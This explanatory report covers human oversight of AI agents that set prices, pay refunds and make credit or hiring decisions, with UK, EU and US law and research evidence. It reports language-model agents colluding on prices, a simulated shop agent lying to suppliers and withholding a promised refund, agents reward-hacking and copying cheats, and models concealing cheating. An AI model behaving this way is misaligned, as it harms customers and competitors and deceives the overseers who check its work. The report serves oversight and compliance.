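# Human oversight and staff training for businesses that let AI agents set prices and make other key decisions

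## What does a business hand over when it uses an AI agent, and who supervises it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions, with little or no step-by-step instruction. A retailer might give an agent the goal of clearing last season's stock without selling below cost. The agent would look up sales and rivals' prices, choose new prices and publish them on the retailer's website. Businesses can also use agents to grant refunds, reorder stock, screen job applicants or assess borrowers. In each case the business gives the agent authority that an employee used to hold. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people watch, correct and, if necessary, stop such software.

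*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, distinguishes AI agents from traditional automation and chatbots. Traditional automation follows predefined rules, while a chatbot mainly generates responses and leaves the user to act on them. An agent takes in its surroundings, decides what to do next and does it. It may also judge when to act and when to ask a person first, which complicates supervision. Unless the business builds in fixed stopping points, nobody can say beforehand when the agent will pause for approval.

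### From a fixed rule to an agent

A pricing algorithm is any program that recommends or sets prices. The CMA's *Pricing algorithms and competition law* (2024) adds that such a program usually uses current and past data about market conditions. Both a one-line spreadsheet rule and an AI agent can qualify. Pricing algorithms differ in how they arrive at a price and, independently, in whether a person makes the final decision on it.

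A hypothetical online shop sells 4,000 kitchen products, and at first its owner prices them with a fixed rule: charge 1% less than the cheapest rival, but never less than cost plus 10%. The rule can change thousands of prices a day without anyone approving them, so automated pricing was already fast before AI. But the supervisor only has to examine the rule, which is short enough to read. Anyone can recompute a price by hand and explain it to a customer. A bad rule does damage across every product it covers. If a rival mistypes a price, for example, the shop will undercut it until its own price reaches cost plus 10%. But the owner can find the faulty line and predict what a correction will do.

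Later the shop buys software that estimates demand from past sales and recommends prices. Each morning it lists 200 suggested changes, and a pricing manager accepts or rejects each one. She can no longer recompute the prices herself, because the software weighs too many factors at once; at best she sees the few that counted most. But she has the final say, so a mistaken suggestion does no harm unless she accepts it. At half a minute per suggestion, the list takes her an hour and forty minutes. How well she catches mistakes depends on how carefully she checks, and people who rely on a machine tend to accept its output, which psychologists call automation bias.

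Now suppose the shop gives an agent a profit goal and some limits, and lets it publish prices itself. If the agent reprices every product every hour, it makes 96,000 pricing decisions a day. Reviewing them at half a minute each would take 800 hours, the work of a hundred people on eight-hour shifts, and would cost far more than the agent could save. The manager therefore has to supervise the goal, the limits and the pattern of results instead of individual prices.

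Decisions also become harder to explain, because an agent built on a language model can write a plausible reason for any price, and that reason may not match how the price was set. Errors can have wider effects as well. Customers see a wrong price before the manager does, and if the agent can also place orders, one bad forecast may lead it to cut a product's price and then buy more of it.

The trend towards agents is fairly clear, although many firms will run a fixed rule, a tool that recommends actions and an agent side by side. The *Mills Review* (2026), a report on AI for Britain's financial conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

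### Prices for everyone and decisions about one person

The decisions that firms delegate to AI agents, or consider delegating, include prices, discounts, refunds, purchasing, credit, insurance and hiring. An ordinary retail price is an offer to everybody, while a decision on a refund, a loan or a job application concerns one identifiable person. Discounts can be of either kind, since a sale is open to everyone but a voucher given to one customer because of her browsing history is a decision about her. An insurance premium is a price, but the insurer usually calculates it from facts about the person who will pay it. In purchasing, the agent commits the firm's own money, and the other party is normally a supplier.

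Ordinary retail prices and decisions about individuals fall under different rules and need different kinds of supervision. Shelf prices are public, so if the agent lists a £300 mixer at £30, orders will surge and someone will notice within hours. A price that is 4% too high is much harder to spot. When an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the business never finds out how well she would have done the job, and she seldom learns why she was rejected. Sales figures won't reveal the mistake, so a supervisor has to check individual files or compare how often the agent rejects people from different groups.

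### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as when the kitchen shop's manager worked through the agent's 200 suggestions. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The shop moves to this arrangement when the agent publishes its own prices and the manager monitors margins, complaints and unusual price changes on a screen. The manager overrides the agent when she rejects or changes what it decided or recommended. An override in the loop stops a price from appearing, while one on the loop usually replaces a price that some customers have already seen or paid.

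Neither arrangement is safer in every case. If a manager has too many decisions to approve beforehand, she may stop reading them. Monitoring the agent instead lets her spend her time on unusual cases, provided that the screen shows them and she can act before much harm is done.

Shops can also mix the two. The agent might change any price by up to 5% on its own and ask the manager about anything larger, or pay refunds below £50 and pass the rest to a person. Whoever sets these thresholds decides which mistakes a person can catch in advance. According to *Agentic AI and consumers*, the agents that businesses now use for tasks such as refunds and customer service mostly work within tight limits like these and often pass cases to people.

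### The people in the chain

The manager is one of several people whose choices shape the agent's prices, and some of them work for other companies. A model company trains the underlying AI model. A software vendor builds a pricing product on that model, connects the product to data sources and decides which settings customers may change. The shop buys and uses the product.

In legal terms, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. The vendor is a provider, and so is the model company for its own products. The shop is a deployer, a business that uses an AI system in its own operations. Regulators consider the shop responsible for the agent's prices.

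Within the business, the pricing manager sets the agent's limits, monitors its results and overrides its decisions when needed. A compliance officer checks that the data the agent uses and the prices it sets are lawful. The board or owner decides how much authority, if any, to delegate to the agent and how many people to pay to supervise it. A vendor's update can change the agent's behaviour overnight without any of them choosing the change.

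The person closest to the decisions therefore tends to know least about the technology, which most firms buy. For *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses in spring 2025. Among those using agents, 65% had bought them ready-made and 12% had developed them in-house. These percentages are rough because they come from only 59 firms. Interviews for the same study also found that even firms already using AI were often unclear about the underlying technology. Small firms also do not have separate people for each role. A respondent at one very small London company called its AI deployment "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary" and attributed this to the company's size.

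The CMA expects both the users and the suppliers of a pricing algorithm to understand how it works, so ignorance is a poor defence for either. Directors can also be held responsible. After two sellers of posters used software to carry out an agreement not to undercut each other on Amazon, one company's managing director was barred from running any UK company for five years.

### How far businesses have gone

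According to the CMA, pricing algorithms are widespread. Agents that set prices on their own are probably still rare, although the official surveys give only indirect evidence about them.

In DSIT's 2025 survey, 16% of British businesses with at least five employees used some form of AI, and 7% of those used agents, or about one business in ninety overall. Some of the answers may be wrong, since very few interviewees could say what agentic AI was. The figure is also old for such a fast-moving technology. The government repeated the survey between January and April 2026 for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using any AI had doubled to 32%.

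Finance looks like another world. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the Bank ran with the FCA and published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The survey also broke those agents down by how much they may do alone, and firms could report several kinds:

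| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms had, or expected to have within a year, agents that approve customer outcomes, start payments or execute trades. The respondents were financial firms such as banks, insurers and investment firms, and the two regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part. The results are a poor guide to other kinds of business, such as furniture shops. Still, well-funded financial firms would probably be among the first to hand consequential decisions to agents, and nearly all of those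 surveyed have kept a person closely involved.

American statistics cover AI in general, and they also suggest that firms delegate sparingly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms were using AI in some business function from December 2025 to May 2026. The share was about 14% in retail and 33.9% in finance and insurance. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed some 117,000 responses to a longer version of the same survey and found that 66% of the firms using AI used it solely to help staff with their tasks. Sales and marketing was the most common use, at 52%, but that category could include a firm that only drafts its advertisements with a chatbot. Sourcing, the function closest to purchasing, was among the least common. In the European Union, 20% of enterprises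 with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, most often to analyse written language, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

Some estimates of AI use are much higher, and they may also be correct. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares two US estimates from late 2025, one of 18% and one of 78%. The lower estimate counts every firm equally, while the higher one weights firms by their number of employees, so a supermarket chain counts for far more than a corner shop. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, adds that surveys of senior executives pick up any use of AI in the company, while narrower questions about particular functions or workers find less. It found that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, and only a tenth of those said they used it extensively. Most companies could therefore "use AI" while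 very few let it make any decisions.

The same surveys provide some early evidence on supervision. In DSIT's 2025 study, 84% of firms using AI reported at least some human input or checking (67% significant, 17% some), and 2% reported none. Saxton reported that the comparable figure for 2026 was 81%, and that 8% of medium-sized firms did no checking. The 2025 survey reached only 700 firms that used AI, so the three-point fall could be due to chance.

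The larger uncertainty is what firms mean by checking. They mostly described an employee reading over text she had asked a chatbot to write, and only a few had a set procedure for it. This kind of check does not work for an agent that changes prices while the employee is asleep. Even among the financial firms, 94% of which had company-wide AI policies or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems in use, according to DIGIT.

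## What can go wrong when an agent sets prices?

A firm that monitors its pricing agent has to know what to look for. Some failures show up in a day's sales figures, but others look like success, and a manager who watches only profit may even reward them.

### Wrong prices and misleading prices

The simplest failure is a price that nobody intended. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking millions of dollars for a textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, presumably to undercut it slightly, while the rival's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before anyone corrected it. An upper limit on the price would have stopped the increases early.

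An AI agent might recognise that a price of $23.7 million is absurd, but it can go wrong in more ways than a rule that does a single multiplication. For example, it may read a supplier's price for one mixer as the price of a case of six, and then sell every mixer below cost. Speed makes such errors expensive. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

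A price can be the amount the shop meant to charge and still mislead shoppers because of how the agent presents it. Suppose the kitchen shop lets its agent test different ways of advertising a £50 pan. The agent may find that "was £80, now £50" sells the most pans, although the shop never charged £80. Because sales rise, the manager considers the test a success. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) also warns that dynamic pricing, in which prices change quickly with market conditions, may make shoppers feel pressured to decide quickly. The CMA now uses its own AI agents to look for breaches of consumer law, and it may spot a false discount before the shop does.

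### Unequal prices and rivals' secrets

An agent that tailors prices or discounts to individuals or areas can discriminate between customers. Tailoring is often lawful, as with student discounts, but it can be unlawful if it makes customers of one sex or ethnic group pay more. An agent can produce such a gap without holding any data on sex or ethnicity. *The Tiger Mom Tax* (2015), an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, found that the Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring, depending on the customer's postcode. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. The company said its prices reflected its costs and local competition, which may well be true. A manager who looked only at revenue by postcode would not have noticed the ethnic disparity.

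An agent may also base a price on competitively sensitive information, which is non-public information, such as a rival's planned prices, that reduces uncertainty about how competitors will act. The CMA tells businesses not to let a rival's confidential information influence their prices, even if they never receive it directly. If the kitchen shop and its main rival buy software from the same vendor, the software might recommend charging £52 because of the rival's plans for next month, and the manager would see only the price. The CMA expects her firm to take care if it could reasonably expect the recommendation to draw on such data, whether or not the vendor has told it.

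### Four routes to collusion

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing algorithms keep prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between people. The CMA describes four ways this can happen, drawn from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

People may agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as the two poster sellers on Amazon did. With the software, the conspirators don't need repeated phone calls, and any cheating is detected at once. The CMA calls this conduct "unambiguously illegal".

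Rivals may instead share an intermediary, such as a software vendor that collects confidential data from all of them and recommends prices to each. The rivals don't need to communicate directly. The US government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, concerned this kind of pooling. In the UK, exchanging information indirectly through a vendor can break the law, and the vendor can be liable too.

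Competition can weaken when sellers react predictably to each other's prices, even if they never communicate. Suppose the kitchen shop's software matches every price cut within a minute. A rival that lowers a £50 kettle to £45 wins hardly any extra customers before the shop follows, and both then earn £5 less on each kettle. Once the rival learns this, it has little reason to cut prices.

An advanced system told to maximise profit may learn by itself that high prices last longer when it does not undercut a competitor. This can happen without anyone at either firm intending it.

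A human agreement or a shared hub usually leaves emails, contracts or data feeds that a compliance officer can find, while predictable reactions and autonomous learning may leave no evidence except the prices. The law is also poorly suited to these last two. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that the traditional American approach depends on finding explicit collusion. The UK's ban on anti-competitive agreements covers such conduct only if it amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice", meaning coordination short of an agreement. The CMA may still be able to intervene by investigating the whole market, which does not require proof of a common understanding.

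### Measuring collusion

To say how collusive a set of prices is, economists compare the sellers' profits with two benchmarks. One is the profit they would earn under normal competition, and the other is the profit they would earn if a single monopolist owned them all:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose two shops would each earn £10,000 a month from mixers if they competed and £16,000 if a monopolist set both prices. If they average £14,500, the index is 4,500 ÷ 6,000, or 0.75. An index of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the shops earn as much as they would under a monopolist. The index measures profit, so 0.75 does not mean that prices are 75% too high, and the price difference could be quite small.

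Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used this index in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) to study Q-learning, an older technique in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward in each situation. Two programs repeatedly set prices for similar products in a simulated market, using both prices from the previous round as input. At first they often chose prices at random, then gradually settled on those that had earned high profits. The index usually ended between 0.7 and 0.9. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. Cartels punish a member that cheats and then forgive it in much the same way. But the learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and 500,000 rounds would take 57 years if prices changed every hour.

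The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software that learns became widely available in 2017. Because no public list showed which stations had bought it, Assad, Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted, by 28% according to a 2020 version of the study. If the software had only forecast demand better, margins should have risen at the lone stations too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. The study's main weakness is that the economists could not confirm which stations used the software or examine how it worked.

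### Agents built on language models

Language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents built on GPT-4 compete for 300 periods. Each agent received the recent prices of both sellers, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers told each agent to seek the highest long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or revealing that the rival was a machine. The agents could not send messages.

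The researchers tried two wordings, either of which a pricing manager could write in good faith, with 21 runs of each. One stressed profit again and told the agent to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both wordings, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first wording also answered that lower prices sell more, so the second wording apparently changed what they focused on.

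Agents with the first wording also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound some runs and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about price wars from another run. The agent then chose substantially higher prices. The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Agents may collude in other ways too. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

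In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether such collusion survives when the sellers differ. They made some agents patient, by telling them to value future profits, and others short-sighted. They also hid the rival's past prices from some agents. They ran most experiments with a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and repeated a few with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

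| Two competing agents | Price against the competitive level, DeepSeek-R1 | Same, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see rival's prices | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, only one sees rival's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both patient, both told not to collude | not tested | −29% |

The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. The patient DeepSeek agents charged $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price and about three quarters of the way to the monopoly price. Adding more sellers eventually made collusion harder. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

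"Fragile" is a fair description of the DeepSeek results, but it fits GPT-5-mini less well. GPT-5-mini's prices stayed at least 36% too high even when the sellers differed, although each of those figures rests on only five runs. The instruction not to collude pushed prices close to cost, so a shop that copied it might lose most of its margin, and a regulator could hardly check which shops had copied it. The CMA nevertheless suggests explicit anti-collusion constraints for pricing tools built on language models, and testing how the tools respond to different prompts.

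Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the technical set-up matters as much as the prompt. Some of their agents chose a price every period from a full record that included the rival's prices, and two such agents kept prices high. Others updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, from a summary of past results, and competed prices down almost to cost. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history made the largest difference. Results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. A firm therefore has to check what data an agent sees and how often it acts, as well as its prompt and model.

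One run from the same study shows how an agent and a simple pricing rule can both end up charging high prices. The rule raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without sales. From the third period on, the agent charged the same price as the rule. Customers split between them, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price. In period 21, both reached the highest price allowed, and they stayed there.

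### Would real markets behave like this?

There are good reasons to doubt it. In these experiments, customers follow a fixed formula, costs never change and no new seller arrives. Most have only two sellers, while an online kitchen shop may face dozens. A well-designed rival can also bring high prices down. In one of Bichler and colleagues' tests, a learning program that took the agent's prices as input stayed just below them and took 71% of the profit, until the agent gave up its high price after about 200 periods. Agents also do not always raise prices. Against slower learning programs, the agents that worked from summaries earned most of the profit by undercutting them.

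The studies also disagree. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion failed when they paired a language model with a Q-learning program, but Fish and colleagues report that their results held with a mix of pricing algorithms. The CMA concludes that researchers have reached no overall consensus. There is also little public data because, according to Keppo and colleagues, businesses adopted language-model pricing only recently. Fish and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but better forecasts could also explain the faster growth.

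Real markets may make collusion easier in one respect. If competing shops buy the same pricing agent and keep the default settings, their agents will be as similar as those in the laboratory. The evidence so far justifies real concern about markets where two or three sellers use similar agents, but much less concern about a market with twenty sellers.

### Agents that ran a shop

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic tested whether an AI agent could run a business. Its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the goods, set the prices and answered customers by message. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, supplied people to restock the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

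The agent made ordinary pricing mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and charged $3 for a cola that staff could take free from a nearby fridge. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, and it was offering these again within days of announcing that it would stop. The agent made these mistakes because it was too accommodating, not because of a rival or a software fault.

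Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models, better cost records and a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before quoting, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as "chief executive" to impose discipline. It approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, so it was a poor substitute for a human supervisor.

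Andon Labs also runs *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. In the first version, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried it, but every model failed in some runs. In a later version, which lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, a record when Andon Labs reported it in February 2026. The agent earned some of that money by lying to suppliers and by promising a customer a refund that it deliberately did not pay. In a variant with several competing machines, it persuaded the other agents to charge the same prices.

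The agent had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, an instruction few real shops would give, and it sometimes seemed to realise that it was in a simulation. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Still, the two trials failed in different ways. The office shop visibly lost money, while the agent in the simulation achieved excellent results alongside its misconduct.

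### Shortcuts

The unpaid refund is an example of what AI researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent meets its target, or appears to, through a shortcut that defeats the target's purpose. A pricing agent told to raise average margins could cancel the shop's least profitable orders.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

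The ranking of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, so the choice of model matters. An agent that received ten tasks a day would cheat about three times a week at a rate of 4.1%, and about six times a day at 62.8%. Nobody knows whether the test rates apply to pricing, which may offer more or fewer loopholes than the test scenarios.

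When a firm runs several agents, cheating can also spread between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents copied cheats they saw in a teammate's work, and that 34% of the agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A supervisor who blocks a cheat should probably also delete it from any record that other agents read.

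### What a supervisor can see

| Failure | What the manager is likely to see | What she will miss without a further check |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing error | A surge in orders, or a price far outside its usual range | An error of a few per cent |
| Misleading price | Higher sales, and perhaps complaints later | Whether the shop ever charged the "was" price |
| Discrimination | Average prices and discounts | Which groups of customers pay more |
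| Rivals' confidential data | A recommended price | Where the vendor's software got its data |
| Collusion | Steady, healthy margins | What prices would be if the sellers competed |
| Shortcut | A target met | How the agent met it |

The shop can get most of the missing information by keeping a history of its prices, comparing what different groups pay and asking its vendor about data sources. Collusion is harder to detect because the competitive price is not recorded anywhere. The researchers could calculate it only because they had invented the market. A healthy margin may come from a popular product or a cheap supplier as easily as from collusion.

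Asking an agent about its pricing will not settle whether it is colluding. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that reading an agent's stated reasoning is not enough to guard against collusion. Agents may also not be honest about taking shortcuts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

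The manager can at least look for warning signs in the prices. She has reason to investigate if her supplier's costs fall and neither her agent nor the rival's lowers its price for weeks, or if every price cut is followed by a quick return to the old level. She would need records of both sellers' prices to notice these patterns, and a profit report does not contain them.

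## When does the law require a person to supervise an agent's decisions?

No general law in the European Union, the United Kingdom, California or New York requires a person to approve an ordinary retail price before an agent publishes it. A misleading or collusive price can still lead to a large fine, so a business supervises the agent mainly to protect itself. Several statutes are stricter about decisions on loans, life and health insurance, and jobs. They either require the business to have someone oversee the software or give the person affected a right to a human review, though most allow the software to decide first.

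### Ordinary prices in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, most of which count as high-risk because their purpose is on a list in the Act. The list includes hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not retail pricing. If the kitchen shop sold to customers in France, the Act would not require anyone to supervise its pricing agent, even if the agent changed every price hourly. The shop would still have to support its staff's AI literacy, and the provider of any agent that chats with customers would have to make sure they know it is a machine, unless that is obvious.

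The shop could lose this light treatment if it bought a general-purpose agent for pricing and then asked it to rank applicants for a warehouse post. Ranking applicants is on the high-risk list, and a business that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider, which are heavier than a deployer's. Vendors run a similar risk if they advertise one agent for every kind of office work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would clarify how to apply the list. According to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, a system with a broad purpose counts as high-risk as a whole if that purpose includes one high-risk use.

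European consumer law deals with prices more directly. A shop that advertises a price cut must normally show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days, so it would break the law if its agent invented a "was" price. An online seller that personalises a price by automated means must tell the customer before they buy. For many breaches that affect several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in those countries. Under EU competition law, collusion can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. None of these rules requires a person to check prices, and a person's approval does not excuse a price that breaks them.

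The law requires even less human supervision of purchasing. If an agent orders 500 kettles too many, it wastes the shop's own money, and the shop will usually have to pay the supplier.

### What the British regulator advises

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) gives the most specific advice on AI agents in Britain. It starts from the principle that a business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent.

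The CMA advises businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. A business should also train its agent to comply with consumer law. For most shops, this means writing suitable instructions, supplying the right data and testing the agent before customers use it. Once the agent is in use, the business should check its results regularly and correct any problem quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable people.

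One of the CMA's examples is a refund agent that overlooks a shop's extended returns policy. Suppose the kitchen shop promises 60 days for returns, and a customer who has changed her mind about an online order asks for a refund on day 40. The agent refuses because the legal right to cancel ends 14 days after delivery, but the shop's promise gives her a contractual right to her money. The CMA suggests that someone with appropriate experience regularly read such exchanges, check the time limits and amounts, and have the agent's prompts changed if the agent gets these wrong. It gives similar advice on marketing, where advertised prices must include all unavoidable charges and any reduction must be genuine.

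The CMA also tells businesses to have a "human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent is making correct decisions. But the CMA's examples all describe regular review, which is closer to a human on the loop. A shop would seem to be following the advice if it checked a sample of last week's refunds, even if it issued them without prior approval.

All this is guidance and creates no separate legal duty to appoint a reviewer. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 mostly prohibits conduct, such as misleading customers, and leaves businesses to decide how to avoid it. They have good reason to try, because the CMA can decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law, fine it and order it to compensate customers. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a shop with annual sales of £1 million could, in theory, be fined 30%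 of its sales.

The CMA gained these powers in April 2025. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations by mid-October 2026. In the six months before that, it had imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered redress of over £2.3 million. Those sums cover consumer law of every kind, so they are weak evidence of how the CMA would treat a shop whose agent made an honest mistake.

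The guidance appears to be unchanged since March. The CMA (2026) still referred businesses to it in a statement on 24 November and announced no revision. The statement was about the British launch of Meta's Muse, a personal AI agent that acts for a consumer.

The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, is also about personal agents. The DRCF is a forum of four British regulators: the CMA, the FCA, the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). In the statement, the regulators explain how existing law applies to personal agents and how they will work together as more people use these agents. Their joint letter to ministers on 16 November was about personal agents too. A shop whose own agent sets prices or pays refunds should therefore look to the March guidance instead.

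### Competition law and the hotels case

The CMA's advice on pricing algorithms, *AI and collusion*, lists steps that businesses "may consider" to avoid breaking competition law. These include keeping rivals' confidential information out of their prices and training staff in how competition law applies to algorithms. In some cases a business may also need to audit the data and statistical methods behind a pricing tool, including one it bought. The CMA does not suggest that a person approve each price, and such approval would seldom reveal collusion.

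Businesses that skip these optional steps must still obey the law behind them. A business that takes part in illegal collusion risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover. Individuals can face fines, disqualification as directors or a criminal conviction. The CMA also offers up to £250,000 to people who report a cartel, and it has extended its leniency policy to firms that confess to sharing sensitive information through a common algorithm. So an employee who discovers that a vendor is pooling rivals' plans has a financial reason to tell the CMA before her employer does.

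A current British case may show how far this law applies to shared data tools. According to the CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), the regulator opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar on 24 February 2026. It suspects that the hotel groups shared competitively sensitive information through CoStar. The tool, STR, gives hotels figures on occupancy, average room rates, revenue per room and future demand, according to the law firm Knights' *CMA investigation into hotel data sharing*.

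The CMA has not yet decided whether it has enough evidence to make a formal accusation, and it stresses that nobody should assume the companies broke the law. It originally planned to finish the first phase, information gathering, in August 2026, but Knights reports that the current phase is now likely to last until January 2027.

The investigation concerns the exchange of data, and the CMA has not said that an AI agent set any room rates. The case still matters to businesses that rely on human approval as a safeguard. A hotel manager might approve every rate herself, using figures that reveal what her rivals plan to charge. If exchanging those figures was illegal, her approval would not make it lawful. The hotel would have done better to check where the figures came from.

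### Pricing laws in California and New York

California's competition statute has explicitly covered shared pricing software since AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. It forbids anyone to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an anti-competitive agreement, or to coerce another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

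The definition does not require the competitors' data to be confidential, so an agent that reads rivals' prices from their websites could qualify if several shops use it. Merely using such an agent is legal, because the ban applies only when there is an agreement or coercion. But AB 325 also made it easier for a plaintiff to get past the first stage of a case, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the businesses acted independently. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company to $6 million and introduced civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

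New York has two narrower laws. Since 10 November 2025, a business that uses a customer's personal data to set her price by algorithm has had to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" next to the price. Each violation can cost up to $1,000. The kitchen shop would need the notice if its agent offered one shopper a $60 pan at $66 because of her browsing history, but not if it charged everyone in New York $60. The second law, in force since 15 December 2025, bans landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates them using data from several owners. It covers software that only recommends rents, so it applies even if the landlord personally approves each one.

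### Loans, insurance and jobs under the AI Act

For high-risk systems used to assess people, the AI Act requires the provider to design the software so that people can oversee it, and the deployer to assign that oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not generally require those people to approve each decision. Under the Act, a bank could let an agent decide on loans by itself, as long as suitable people supervised it properly.

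Each category on the high-risk list has limits. The credit category covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but not those that assess companies or detect financial fraud. For insurance, the Act lists only life and health policies, so it does not cover a car insurer's pricing model. The employment category is wider and includes software that places targeted job advertisements, filters applications, evaluates candidates, or helps to decide on promotion or dismissal.

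A system in one of these categories may still not count as high-risk if it does only a minor task and poses no significant risk. Software that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify for this exception. The Act always treats profiling of individuals in these categories as high-risk, so the exception does not cover software that profiles and ranks job applicants. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see them.

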